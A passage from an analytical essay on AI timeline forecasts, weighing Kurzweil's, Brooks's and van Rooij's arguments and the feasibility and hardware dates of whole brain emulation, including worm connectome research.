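The brake also may not always operate. Biologists had no good account of how cells copy their genes until 1953, when Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA. The basic idea then became simple enough for a schoolchild to draw. Allen and Greaves allowed for such breakthroughs in a remark included in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of excerpts with an argument map. They said that "unpredictable flashes of insight" interrupt the slow work of the laboratory and that major breakthroughs don't arrive when predicted. If so, one could arrive early. This supports refusing to give a date better than it supports predicting a very long wait.

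### Kurzweil's reply from the genome

In *Kurzweil responds*, a rebuttal published on 19 October, Kurzweil (2011) defended his law by comparing it with thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas particle, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He thought that individual technology projects were likewise unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of computing followed a steady path. For example, when engineers saw that they could not shrink vacuum tubes much further, they had a strong reason to look for a replacement. This may be a fair defence of the trend in hardware, but Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about software.

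He took Allen to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, and he called this impossible because the brain's design would then need hundreds of trillions of bytes. A rough calculation supports his figure. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 bits, or a little under 5 bytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so a list of where each one leads would fill more than 400 trillion bytes.

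The human genome is too small to list the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one. It has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 800 million bytes in Kurzweil's rounding. Much of it repeats, and he estimated that lossless compression could reduce it to about 50 million bytes. According to a Slashdot commenter (2010), he took about half of that to concern the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat itself on a huge scale, with around a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms in the cortex alone.

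If the calculation is roughly right, there is a limit to how much of the brain's inborn design scientists have to discover. That answers the claim that the brain has endless levels of complexity, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that every brain is unique. In a passage that Science 2.0 quotes, Kurzweil says that the genome limits the information in the brain *before* it interacts with the environment. Chance and experience can make every connection in an adult's brain different without the genome specifying any of them. Kurzweil accepts that learning adds a lot of information and replies that AI systems can learn too, which seems fair.

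Kurzweil also cannot use the size of the design to work out how long it will take to find. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he and his critic, the biologist PZ Myers, agree that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome, and that scientists have to examine the brain itself. Even a short design can be very hard to understand. For example, one simple rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Mathematicians have been unable for more than eighty years to prove whether repeating this rule always leads to 1. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million different programs of that length, and knowing that one of them is right is not enough to predict when someone will find it.

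Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He conceded that scientists need to know in detail how each type of neuron works and then how the brain's functional modules connect. He and Allen agree on this but disagree about how fast scientists will gain that knowledge. Kurzweil added, almost in passing, that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This threatens Allen's argument more than Kurzweil's point about the genome does, because if it remains true all the way to human-level AI, the speed of neuroscience does not matter.

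### Brooks and the Moon

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reports in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that when experts are surveyed about how long human-level AI will take, his estimate is usually ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic one. He describes typical predictions as two, three or seven decades. If the next longest estimate were seventy years, his would be 700 to 1,400 years.

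He compares AI with flight. The methods AI researchers first developed, from 1956 onwards, were like balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was like powered aircraft. He says deep learning will improve and change the world, but reaching human-level AI is like reaching the Moon, which takes rockets. Rockets work on different principles from aircraft, and nobody in AI has invented their equivalent.

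Brooks adds that building human-level AI is like building a rocket without knowing how strong gravity is. On a planet with the same density as Earth but twice the diameter, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not get people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly about whether such rockets would reach the Moon, and he thinks we know as little now about what human-level AI requires.

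If one accepts the comparison, it is a reason to think that present methods will fall short, but not to expect centuries of waiting, since predicting a late date requires the same missing knowledge as predicting an early one. The history of flight does not suggest a long wait either. Astronauts walked on the Moon less than 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, because other engineers had developed rockets while aeroplanes were still improving. Brooks admits that he held his beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. A reader who commented on the essay preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. Chemists once thought that living things contained a vital force they could never supply, then learned step by step to make increasingly complex molecules. On that view, there would be many useful partial minds on the way to human-level AI, whereas there is little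 on the way to the Moon.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) had no doubt that human-level AI is possible in principle, but he suspected that humans may not be smart enough to work out how to build it. Research aimed at general intelligence seemed to him stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that had troubled the field for at least fifty years. No program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and decades of work on a worm with 302 neurons had not produced a full simulation of the worm.

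Brooks also warns against treating future technology as magic. If someone had handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton could not have guessed its limits and might have supposed it would give off light forever without recharging. Brooks is criticizing people who credit future AI with unlimited powers, but the example also applies to timing, because Newton could not have predicted when the phone would be invented.

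Unlike most people in this dispute, Brooks keeps a public record of his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. For instance, he had hoped someone would by now have demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but nobody has.

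Brooks's record deserves some weight, but less than it first seems to. He often predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so only an early arrival can prove him wrong. He also grades his own predictions, and has added a category for products that look like what he said would take longer but aren't, in his view, what their makers promised, such as taxis that drive themselves with remote human help.

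His most clearly successful AI prediction is a problem for the view that predicting when an invention will arrive requires understanding it. In 2018 he predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fitted this prediction in 2023, though he says he had no idea that it would be them. He based the dates on his experience of how fast new research ideas spread.

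The list is also far more modest than the analogy. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, includes these among the predictions still open:

- an AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030;
- a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048;
- a robot that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does, not before 2050.

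A robot that met the last condition in 2051 would fit the list but would be very hard to reconcile with a wait of many centuries for human-level AI. So far the record mostly supports his judgement that robots will reach homes and streets more slowly than companies promise. But one of his reasons from 2017 has weakened, since he now credits coding assistants with real progress, though he calls their field narrow.

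The scorecard contains a better guide to forecasting than the analogy does. The day before he published the original list, Brooks almost added a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200. He left it out because the market made no sense to him and he had no expertise in it, so he had no basis for a prediction. By his own account, he also does not know how far AI has to go, though he might reply that AI is different because he has worked in it for fifty years.

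### A proof that learning cannot get there

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues say they have formally proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". Their proof concerns AI that learns from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof fails.

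Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, so that anything too hard for Ingenia should be too hard for real engineers. Ingenia can draw samples of data, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some set length, that meets this condition:

chance of a human-like response ≥ (number of human-like responses ÷ number of possible responses) + a small margin

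If a situation allows 100 responses and five of them are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The margin may shrink as the situations get longer, though not too fast, and Ingenia does not have to succeed every time. This standard is very low, so if nobody could meet it in a reasonable time, nobody could train a machine to behave like a person.

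A problem is intractable if the time any method needs to solve it grows out of control as the problem gets larger. If each extra item doubled the time, for example, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, a person receives sample strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. The person is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and has to say which is true. Computer scientists regard this problem as intractable under a standard but unproven assumption.

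Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could feed it the labelled strings. If it returned a program that beat guessing, the labels would have a pattern, and if it kept failing, they would have none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Nobody can do that, so no such method exists.

If the proof worked, no realistic increase in data or computing would be enough to train a human-like AI this way, however fast neuroscience advanced. That would rule out the most popular version of what Allen and Greaves called building from scratch, and developers would need another method.

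Guerzhoy argues that the proof doesn't use the same kind of data as the task it describes. The task involves human situations and human behaviour, but the proof allows data that follow almost any pattern a computer could generate in reasonable time, and Ingenia's method has to cope with all of them. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

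He demonstrates the flaw by replacing human behaviour with something easier. The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to people, so it would also show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, although machines learned to do that in 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell pictures of above-average brightness from darker ones. On his reading, van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

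Guerzhoy considers several ways to rescue the proof. One, suggested by van Rooij, is that the data are limited to patterns a computer could generate quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this limit still allows data that no person would naturally produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is practically impossible to reverse. Someone might also argue that people can carry out any procedure, including scrambling, so some human behaviour is impossible to learn. But people have limited memories and would need pen and paper. The learner's job might become much easier if the data included this written working. If the data left out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner would fail for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

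A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely. It would probably also have to show that no learning method has built-in biases that suit human behaviour, as the design of some neural networks suits photographs. Guerzhoy thinks these are serious barriers to repairing the proof, though he does not claim that human behaviour is learnable. I think his objection defeats the proof as it stands, but it leaves the arrival date of human-level AI as uncertain as before.

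Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also go beyond "far off" and argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Their reasons are that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that people live in open-ended surroundings where past patterns are a poor guide to what comes next. They reject the kind of argument Deutsch makes from the laws of physics. They also say AI test scores are unreliable because the questions leak into training data, the tests have flaws, and developers optimise for them.

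Landgrebe and Smith may be right about the tests, but a machine could do a person's work without being a model of that person. Nobody can predict what a particular doctor will say to the next patient, but another doctor can treat that patient just as well. The open-ended surroundings are a more serious difficulty. People act intelligently in them, though, so either a brain can do this without the kind of model Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, or such a model is possible.

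### Does understanding have to come first?

The argument that human-level AI is far off because nobody understands the mind assumes that understanding must come before the machine and that it will come slowly. Allen and Greaves offer some evidence that it will come slowly, citing the uneven history of neuroscience, and Brooks cites fifty years of stubborn problems. They offer much less evidence that it must come first. Allen and Greaves more or less assert this, and the failures of AI up to 2011 or 2017 show only that nobody had yet succeeded, with or without a theory of the mind.

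Other technologies do not settle whether understanding must come first. Medieval masons built vaults without a theory of forces, but the physicists who built the first transistor in 1947 relied heavily on the quantum theory of solids, and it is hard to imagine them stumbling on it without that theory. Anyone who says that human-level AI will be like the transistor needs a reason specific to minds.

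Brooks unintentionally provides some evidence for the other side. He complains that the artificial neurons inside large language models follow designs from between 1943 and 1960, and are extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscientists have learned since. He expects researchers to look for replacements because the present systems cost so much to train. But the use of these old designs also means that engineers made the biggest advance on his list while ignoring about sixty years of discoveries about real neurons.

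The effect of this argument on a forecast depends on how sure the forecaster is that understanding has to come first. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a theory of the mind is more than fifty years away, and thinks there is a 50% chance that building human-level AI without such a theory would also take more than fifty years. To be 90% confident that human-level AI is more than fifty years away, they would have to be about 89% sure that nobody can build it without the theory. If they were only 60% sure of that, their confidence would fall to 77% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%). That is still a late forecast, but it leaves a 23% chance of human-level AI within fifty years.

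## The case for copying a brain without understanding it

Advocates of whole brain emulation argue that engineers who copied a human brain closely enough would have a machine that could think, without waiting for the idea that Deutsch says is missing. Winfield's cathedral builder has all the stones but no plan. The advocates reply that he could copy a finished cathedral, because every healthy human brain is already a working example of general intelligence. A mason who copied an old cathedral stone by stone would produce a building that stood, even if he didn't know why it stood.

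Cannon made this reply to Allen in 2011. He expected people to be able to model human brains at some point this century, provided that scanners kept improving exponentially and experts were not wrong about the brain's complexity by many orders of magnitude. Allen had objected that a scan misses how the brain's parts behave. Cannon cited functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records living brains at work, and asked what he was missing. He was mostly missing how little detail fMRI captures. It tracks changes in blood flow, and each point in a typical image averages over a cubic millimetre or more of tissue, which holds tens of thousands of neurons. His general argument could still hold with a better scanner, but only if someone can say what that scanner would have to record and what engineers would do with the recording.

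Sandberg and Bostrom tried to say this in their 2008 roadmap, which came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before. They called it a first draft. They accepted the writer Nick Szabo's demand that people who design an untested technology list the assumptions that could turn out false and the experiments that would check them.

### What counts as a copy

A simulation, in the roadmap's terms, reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Sandberg and Bostrom make this exact by describing a system with two rules:

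next state = f(input, present state)

output = g(present state)

A program simulates the system if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system if it also updates its state by the same rule, f, apart from how it labels the states. A program that looked up each basket's total in a table of all possible baskets would simulate Marr's cash register. To emulate the register, it would have to add the digits and carry, as the register does.

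Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that engineers could write down f for a whole brain without a theory of the mind, because f consists of a vast number of small rules that each apply in one place. They would need a database of the brain's parts, with their types, states and connections, and local update rules for how each kind of part changes from moment to moment in response to its neighbours. A computer would then apply the rules repeatedly. This requires only component understanding. For instance, rhythms shared by many neurons may help the brain to bind separate features into a single concept. If so, an accurate copy of the neurons will produce the rhythms, even if the programmers don't know about them.

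The copy could not be used to predict what the original person was about to do. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in their starting state grow until two copies behave quite differently. But people think well despite the noise in their brains, so Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy's errors be smaller than that noise. The copy might order a different lunch from the original person, but it would still be a lunch that person could have ordered.

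They also rank what a project might achieve, from a list of parts to a copy that is the same person as the original. A timeline forecast for human-level AI needs only a middle level, an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and the human capacity to learn. For this purpose, the copy doesn't need to have anyone's memories or be the same person as the original.

### Scanning, interpreting and simulating

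Sandberg and Bostrom write that copying a brain requires the ability to scan it, interpret the scan as a software model, and run the model.

They expect the scanning to destroy the brain, because scanning a living one in enough detail looks much harder. Technicians would chemically fix the brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to distinguish blocks of tissue measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A cubic millimetre contains 800 trillion such blocks.

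Interpretation means turning the pictures into the database. Software would correct distortions, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify cell types and estimate the numbers the update rules require. An electron microscope shows shapes and connections well but reveals little about chemistry, so nobody yet knows whether you can tell what a synapse does from how it looks. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this on nervous tissue that biologists already understand.

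To run the model, engineers need enough memory and processing power, and a body and surroundings, which can be virtual, for the brain to interact with. Simulating the body would take about a hundred trillion calculations per second and a convincing environment several hundred trillion, both tiny amounts compared with what the brain itself would need.

The capability that matures last will determine how much warning people get. If computers are the bottleneck, people will see emulations of small animals first and larger ones later, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human. If interpretation is the bottleneck, computers may already be powerful enough to emulate a human brain when somebody solves it, and researchers could go from simple animals to people suddenly. So a forecaster who sees no emulated mice cannot conclude that emulated humans are decades away without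 knowing which capability is missing.

### A copied chip

People have already carried out all three steps on something much simpler than a brain, the MOS 6502 processor. This 1970s chip and its close relatives ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of a 6502 and photographed the silicon under a microscope. Using software and human labelling, the group identified 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. It then wrote a program that calculates the voltage on each wire and the state of each transistor from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. The simulated chip can start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, but it runs too slowly for anyone to play them.

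Neither the transistors nor the simulator contains any rules about gorillas or barrels. The simulator models only the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor, which is enough to run the game.

Jonas and Kording used the simulated chip to test the methods neuroscientists use to study brains. They removed each transistor in turn, as a neurologist might study patients with damage in different places. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, because those transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, that only that game happened to need. A careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Five other transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest point on the screen,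 although none of them had a direct role in setting it. Searching for patterns across all the transistors at once did identify the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but it revealed little about how the chip processes information.

They had complete data about a chip that many engineering students understand, but these methods did not produce the explanation those students learn. So a device can be easy to copy even when it is hard to explain, and the argument for emulation depends on this possibility. The result is also evidence against the view that a complete map of the brain would soon lead to a theory of intelligence.

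But the people who simulated the chip already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, which Jonas and Kording say helped. The chip has one type of transistor, with three terminals, and it always responds in the same way to the same inputs. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which are partly random and have thousands of times as many inputs. Nobody yet has a technique for determining how each one responds. The people simulating the chip also knew it was a digital processor, so they could ignore the temperature of the silicon and the exact shape of the wires. Nobody knows as well which details of a neuron can be ignored.

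### Are brain cells simpler than brains?

The economist Robin Hanson bets that people will be able to model neurons well enough. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, he argues that ordinary AI researchers have to find a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulators have to replace only what a brain cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. A model can leave out most of what the cell does to feed itself, repair itself and fight infection.

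Brain emulation also needs scanners and computers, but Hanson argues that these do not change the comparison much. The simpler the cells are, the less detail the scan has to capture and the smaller the computer can be. He points out that scientists have had some success modelling cells in the parts of the brain that first process sight and sound, and that these cells seem to do fairly simple jobs, as most cells in other organs do.

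Hanson says he would be wrong only if the best *substitute* for a brain were simpler than the best substitute for a cell, even though a brain itself cannot be simpler than one of its cells. That would happen if intelligence were fundamentally simple, but evolution had produced it in a way that depended on the full complexity of cells. He finds this unlikely because evolution favors designs that use fewer resources, and because people do such a wide range of tasks that a system able to do them all is probably complicated.

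A reader who had worked in a laboratory that simulated biological neural networks replied that the lab found networks easier to model than single neurons. But the networks were easier to model because the lab built them from very simple neurons, and the reader did not claim that such a network could replace a brain. Hanson would be right if neurons that simple were good enough.

His comparison is weaker on timing. He assumes that people must understand a thing well enough to design its replacement, so a more complicated replacement takes longer. AI developers who train their systems would dispute this, because training can produce a very complicated program that nobody designed. Even if cells are much simpler than brains, the route that looks harder could be quicker.

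### How far down the copy has to go

The roadmap depends on several assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom set out in a list. Apart from the hypothesis that engineers need to understand only the parts, they assume that:

- a computer could in principle calculate what the brain does, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour;
- somewhere between the atom and the whole brain, there is a level of detail below which the smaller workings make no difference (scale separation);
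- scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately (component tractability);
- somebody can build a computer large enough to run the model;
- the copy needs only the brain and some parts of the body.

Scale separation matters most, because without it there is no level below which engineers can leave out the brain's details. A physicist can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom, because the atoms act on a very different scale from the beam. An engineer can likewise predict what a computer will do from its ones and zeros, without calculating the currents inside. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without following the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain is like the fluid rather than the laser.

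Nobody knows how much detail a model of a brain can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a decision about a sensation, so quite small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. They think the cut-off might be at the synapse, in which case a simple formula for the synapse's strength could replace its chemistry. Or it might be lower, in which case the model would record the concentration of each chemical but not the position of each molecule.

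However, the brain's smaller components are easier to model. The physics of molecules is well understood, whereas nobody can say in full what a region of the brain computes. So the more detailed the simulation, the less engineers need to know about how brains work, but the computing power required rises very quickly. If biologists cannot find a good formula for a synapse, for example, engineers can try to simulate its chemistry instead.

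An informal poll at the workshop found a consensus for three neighbouring levels of detail. The simplest treats neurons as units that fire, the next adds the electrical state of each small section of a neuron, and the deepest adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters. Two participants thought a simpler model might do, and two others thought the first emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. These answers were guesses from people interested enough in emulation to attend a workshop on it.

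### Turning detail into dates

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when $1 million would first buy a computer that could run a human brain at normal speed. The electrical level works like this. They divide the brain's neurons into about 10¹⁵ compartments (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), each a section small enough to treat as uniform. Updating a compartment takes about 10³ operations, and the program has to do it 10⁴ times a second:

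10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ steps per second = 10²² operations per second

On a budget of $1 million, each dollar would have to buy 10¹⁶ operations per second. In 2007, a dollar spent on an ordinary computer bought about 2.3 million, so the price of the same performance would have to fall tenfold about 9.6 times. That price was falling tenfold about every 6.4 years. At that rate, the wait would be about 61 years, until 2068.

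Supercomputers were improving faster, by a factor of ten every 3.7 years, and Sandberg and Bostrom used this trend to predict 2033. That date appears to rest on a mistake. They started from Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An appendix lists its price as about $100 million, but the published dates work out only if it cost $1 million. At $100 million, Roadrunner provided about 10⁷ operations per second per dollar, a billionth of what was needed. Nine tenfold improvements, at 3.7 years each, would take until 2041.

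The table gives the dates as published. Correcting the supercomputer dates would add seven or eight years to each.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each compartment | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
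| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Simulating the brain's chemical concentrations instead of its electrical states takes a thousand times as much computation. That delays the date by 11 years on one trend and 19 on the other. A project willing to spend $1 billion could avoid this delay by buying a computer a thousand times as powerful.

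By 2026, some evidence favors the ordinary trend over the supercomputer trend. The formulas imply that a dollar should now buy about 750 billion operations per second on the supercomputer trend and 2.3 billion on the ordinary one. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that became the world's top-ranked in late 2024, cost about $600 million and ran at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is about 3 billion per dollar, so prices would have had to fall more than two-hundredfold in two years to match the supercomputer trend. El Capitan has roughly the power that the model of firing neurons needs, and on the supercomputer trend, even after the correction, that much power should cost $1 million by now.

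Graphics chips are cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that these chips might already have provided 5 billion operations per second per dollar in 2008. A leading consumer card of 2025, at its list price of about $2,000, provided around 50 billion per dollar. These operations are less precise than those in the supercomputer ranking, but they may be precise enough to simulate neurons. Even so, 50 billion is a fifteenth of what the faster trend implies, which is a reason to favour the roadmap's later dates.

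Forecasters can look up hardware prices and correct for them, but they can't look up how detailed the copy of the brain must be, which affects the date just as much. If the workshop's consensus was right, the ordinary trend gives dates from 2042 to 2087, depending on which of its three levels of detail is enough. If the two participants who wanted more detail were right, the dates run into the next century. These dates are for an affordable computer and don't include any time scientists may still need to scan a brain and work out the update rules.

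### "Some functional understanding"

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulating a brain requires "some functional understanding". Engineers have to decide what a scan should record based on which features affect what the brain does. They also need at least a rough idea of how a working brain behaves to check that the copy works.

This weakens the comparison with the mason, who knows what to copy because he can see that the stones hold the building up and the pigeons don't. A scanner that recorded everything would avoid the problem, but it would have to record down to single molecules, and the published dates for that level are 2111 and 2201.

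Sandberg and Bostrom reply that engineers mostly need to understand small things, such as what a type of synapse does to a signal, which is far less than a theory of intelligence. Engineers could also learn these things as they work. They could build a very detailed model of a small piece of brain and a simpler model of the same piece, then compare them. If the two behave alike, the extra detail was unnecessary, at least for that piece. To test their software for interpreting scans, they could generate an artificial network with known wiring, produce simulated slices of it, and see whether the software reconstructs the network correctly.

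That is a good answer to people who say that emulation needs a theory of the mind, but it also means that the date depends on discoveries about neurons and synapses, which can't be predicted from hardware trends alone. Sandberg and Bostrom say that more money could quickly increase the number of microscopes and processors but would do less to speed up neuroscience.

### Whether minds have layers

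Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, doubts that anyone can separate a brain's important workings from the details underneath. Computers have separate layers because engineers designed them that way. A person can use a web browser without knowing about transistors, and a programmer can move the browser to a different processor. Nobody designed the brain, however. Psychologists and chemists describe it at different levels to help them understand it, and Schulman warns against assuming that the brain itself is divided into those levels.

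Schulman thinks the evidence suggests a "tangled hierarchy", in which changes in the mind alter the brain and changes in the brain's chemistry alter the mind. He applies this to a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn found it astonishing to suppose that the person would go on talking normally but gradually stop meaning anything. Schulman replies that if a neuron does more than pass on electrical signals, the surgeons are slowly killing the patient. Since neurons have no designer to supply their specifications, the surgeons could never be certain that a chip matched. He asks whether a processor that got 99.9% of its operations right would be good enough to run a program with billions of instructions.

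Kurzweil, whom Schulman quotes, answers that if neurons aren't the right level to simulate, engineers can simulate something smaller, which may delay the project by only a decade or two. The roadmap's figures support this if the right level is one or two levels below neurons, but not if it is single molecules.

A better reply is that nature has separable layers too. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets long before anyone knew what planets were made of. Schulman is right that a complete description of a physical system has to include its lower levels, but an emulation only has to be accurate to within the brain's own noise. Brains keep working through fevers, coffee and the death of some of their cells, whereas a processor with random faults would not. They don't tolerate every small change, though, since very small amounts of some drugs can dramatically alter a person's mental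 state.

Schulman discussed the point again in a post for The New Atlantis, after news reports that a computer simulation had matched the brainpower of a cat. He accepted that low-level errors might cancel out, but said they might equally build up into wildly different behaviour, and that nobody knew which details could safely be left out. A physicist argued in the comments that neurons are so noisy that exact biological accuracy cannot matter, and that a computer can simulate a jet engine without being one. Schulman replied that he had not called emulation impossible and considered it an open question.

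The cat simulation was named for the number of neurons it contained, but each was a very simple model. Schulman pointed out that by simplifying them further, the researchers could have run an "ape-scale" or "human-scale" simulation on the same computer, and the new label would have meant just as little. Forecasters therefore can't measure progress towards emulation by counting simulated neurons unless the neurons are accurate enough, and this again requires knowing the right level of detail.

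### What the wiring leaves out

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and their connections, would not be enough to reproduce a mind. He emphasises neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. They can alter a neuron's firing pattern or silence a whole circuit while every connection stays in place. Even in a worm with about 300 neurons, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person sleepy, excited or calm, probably without changing the wiring.

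This is a strong argument against copying only the wiring, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed that. They say a model probably has to include every way these chemicals act on neurons. Scientists had identified more than 200 neuromodulators by 2008, and the roadmap cites an estimate that about 50 more transmitters remained to be found over roughly the next 20 years. Biologists then have to measure what each one does, which is harder than finding it.

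Mandelbaum expects something like this reply and says that it leaves advocates of emulation with a dilemma. They may say that the mind depends on what its parts do, but that those parts are smaller than neurons. Engineers would then need much more information, and emulation may be further off than even sceptics suppose (he has in mind Sandberg's later estimate of a 50% chance by 2064). Otherwise, advocates may have to accept the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that only the right kind of living tissue can have experiences. In that case, no computer program could be conscious, however detailed.

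Sandberg and Bostrom had already allowed for extra detail. Including the brain's chemicals moves their date from 2068 to 2087, which is a long delay but doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

Mandelbaum argues that consciousness matters to human-level AI, even though such an AI only has to do intellectual work. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy of a brain without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it would have no reason to do anything. Its owners would then have a giant calculator that they neither understood nor knew how to control.

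But an emulation, by definition, reproduces the internal causes of behaviour. Suppose an accountant finishes the accounts because she dreads her manager. If the dread affects what her neurons do, an accurate copy has to include that effect, and the copy will finish the accounts whether or not it feels dread. If a living process that no program can reproduce moves her to act, the copy will behave wrongly, and its engineers will be able to see that the project has failed. So the biological theory could be true without preventing a copied brain from doing a person's job.

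Mandelbaum gives reasons for serious scepticism about emulation but does not claim to have refuted it. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an experiment that bears on most of those reasons. Researchers would train an animal with a small brain, such as a snail or an insect, then scan its brain and run the copy. If the copy responds as the animal was trained to, the scan has captured whatever stores that memory.

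## How far brain copying has come, and how much understanding it needs

Nobody has carried out Sandberg and Bostrom's experiment with a trained animal. The easiest animal to try it on should be *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons by the usual count. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. If engineers needed only the wiring to copy a nervous system, they could have copied this one decades ago.

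### Forty years with a worm's wiring diagram

The diagram took fifteen years to make. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) recount in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the biologists' computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They combined sections from five worms into one diagram with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 nerve-to-muscle connections, and 600 gap junctions, which pass electric current directly between cells. Biologists have since mapped about ten worms individually.

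Simulation has gone more slowly. OpenWorm, an open project that began in about 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons drive the body without receiving any sensory feedback. Another model, BAAIWorm, added that feedback in 2024. It simulates 136 of the neurons in electrical detail, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked five of the model neurons against recordings from real ones and estimated the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. A program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Both models cover only a small part of what worms do, and nobody has shown that either one works internally as a worm does.

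A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, how a neuron turns its inputs into an output, or how experience changes either. It also misses signals that travel outside the wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often spread differently from what the diagram would suggest, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small proteins that act as neuromodulators. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes any.

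There is also no single correct wiring diagram, because two genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Nobody knows how many of those differences affect the worms' behavior.

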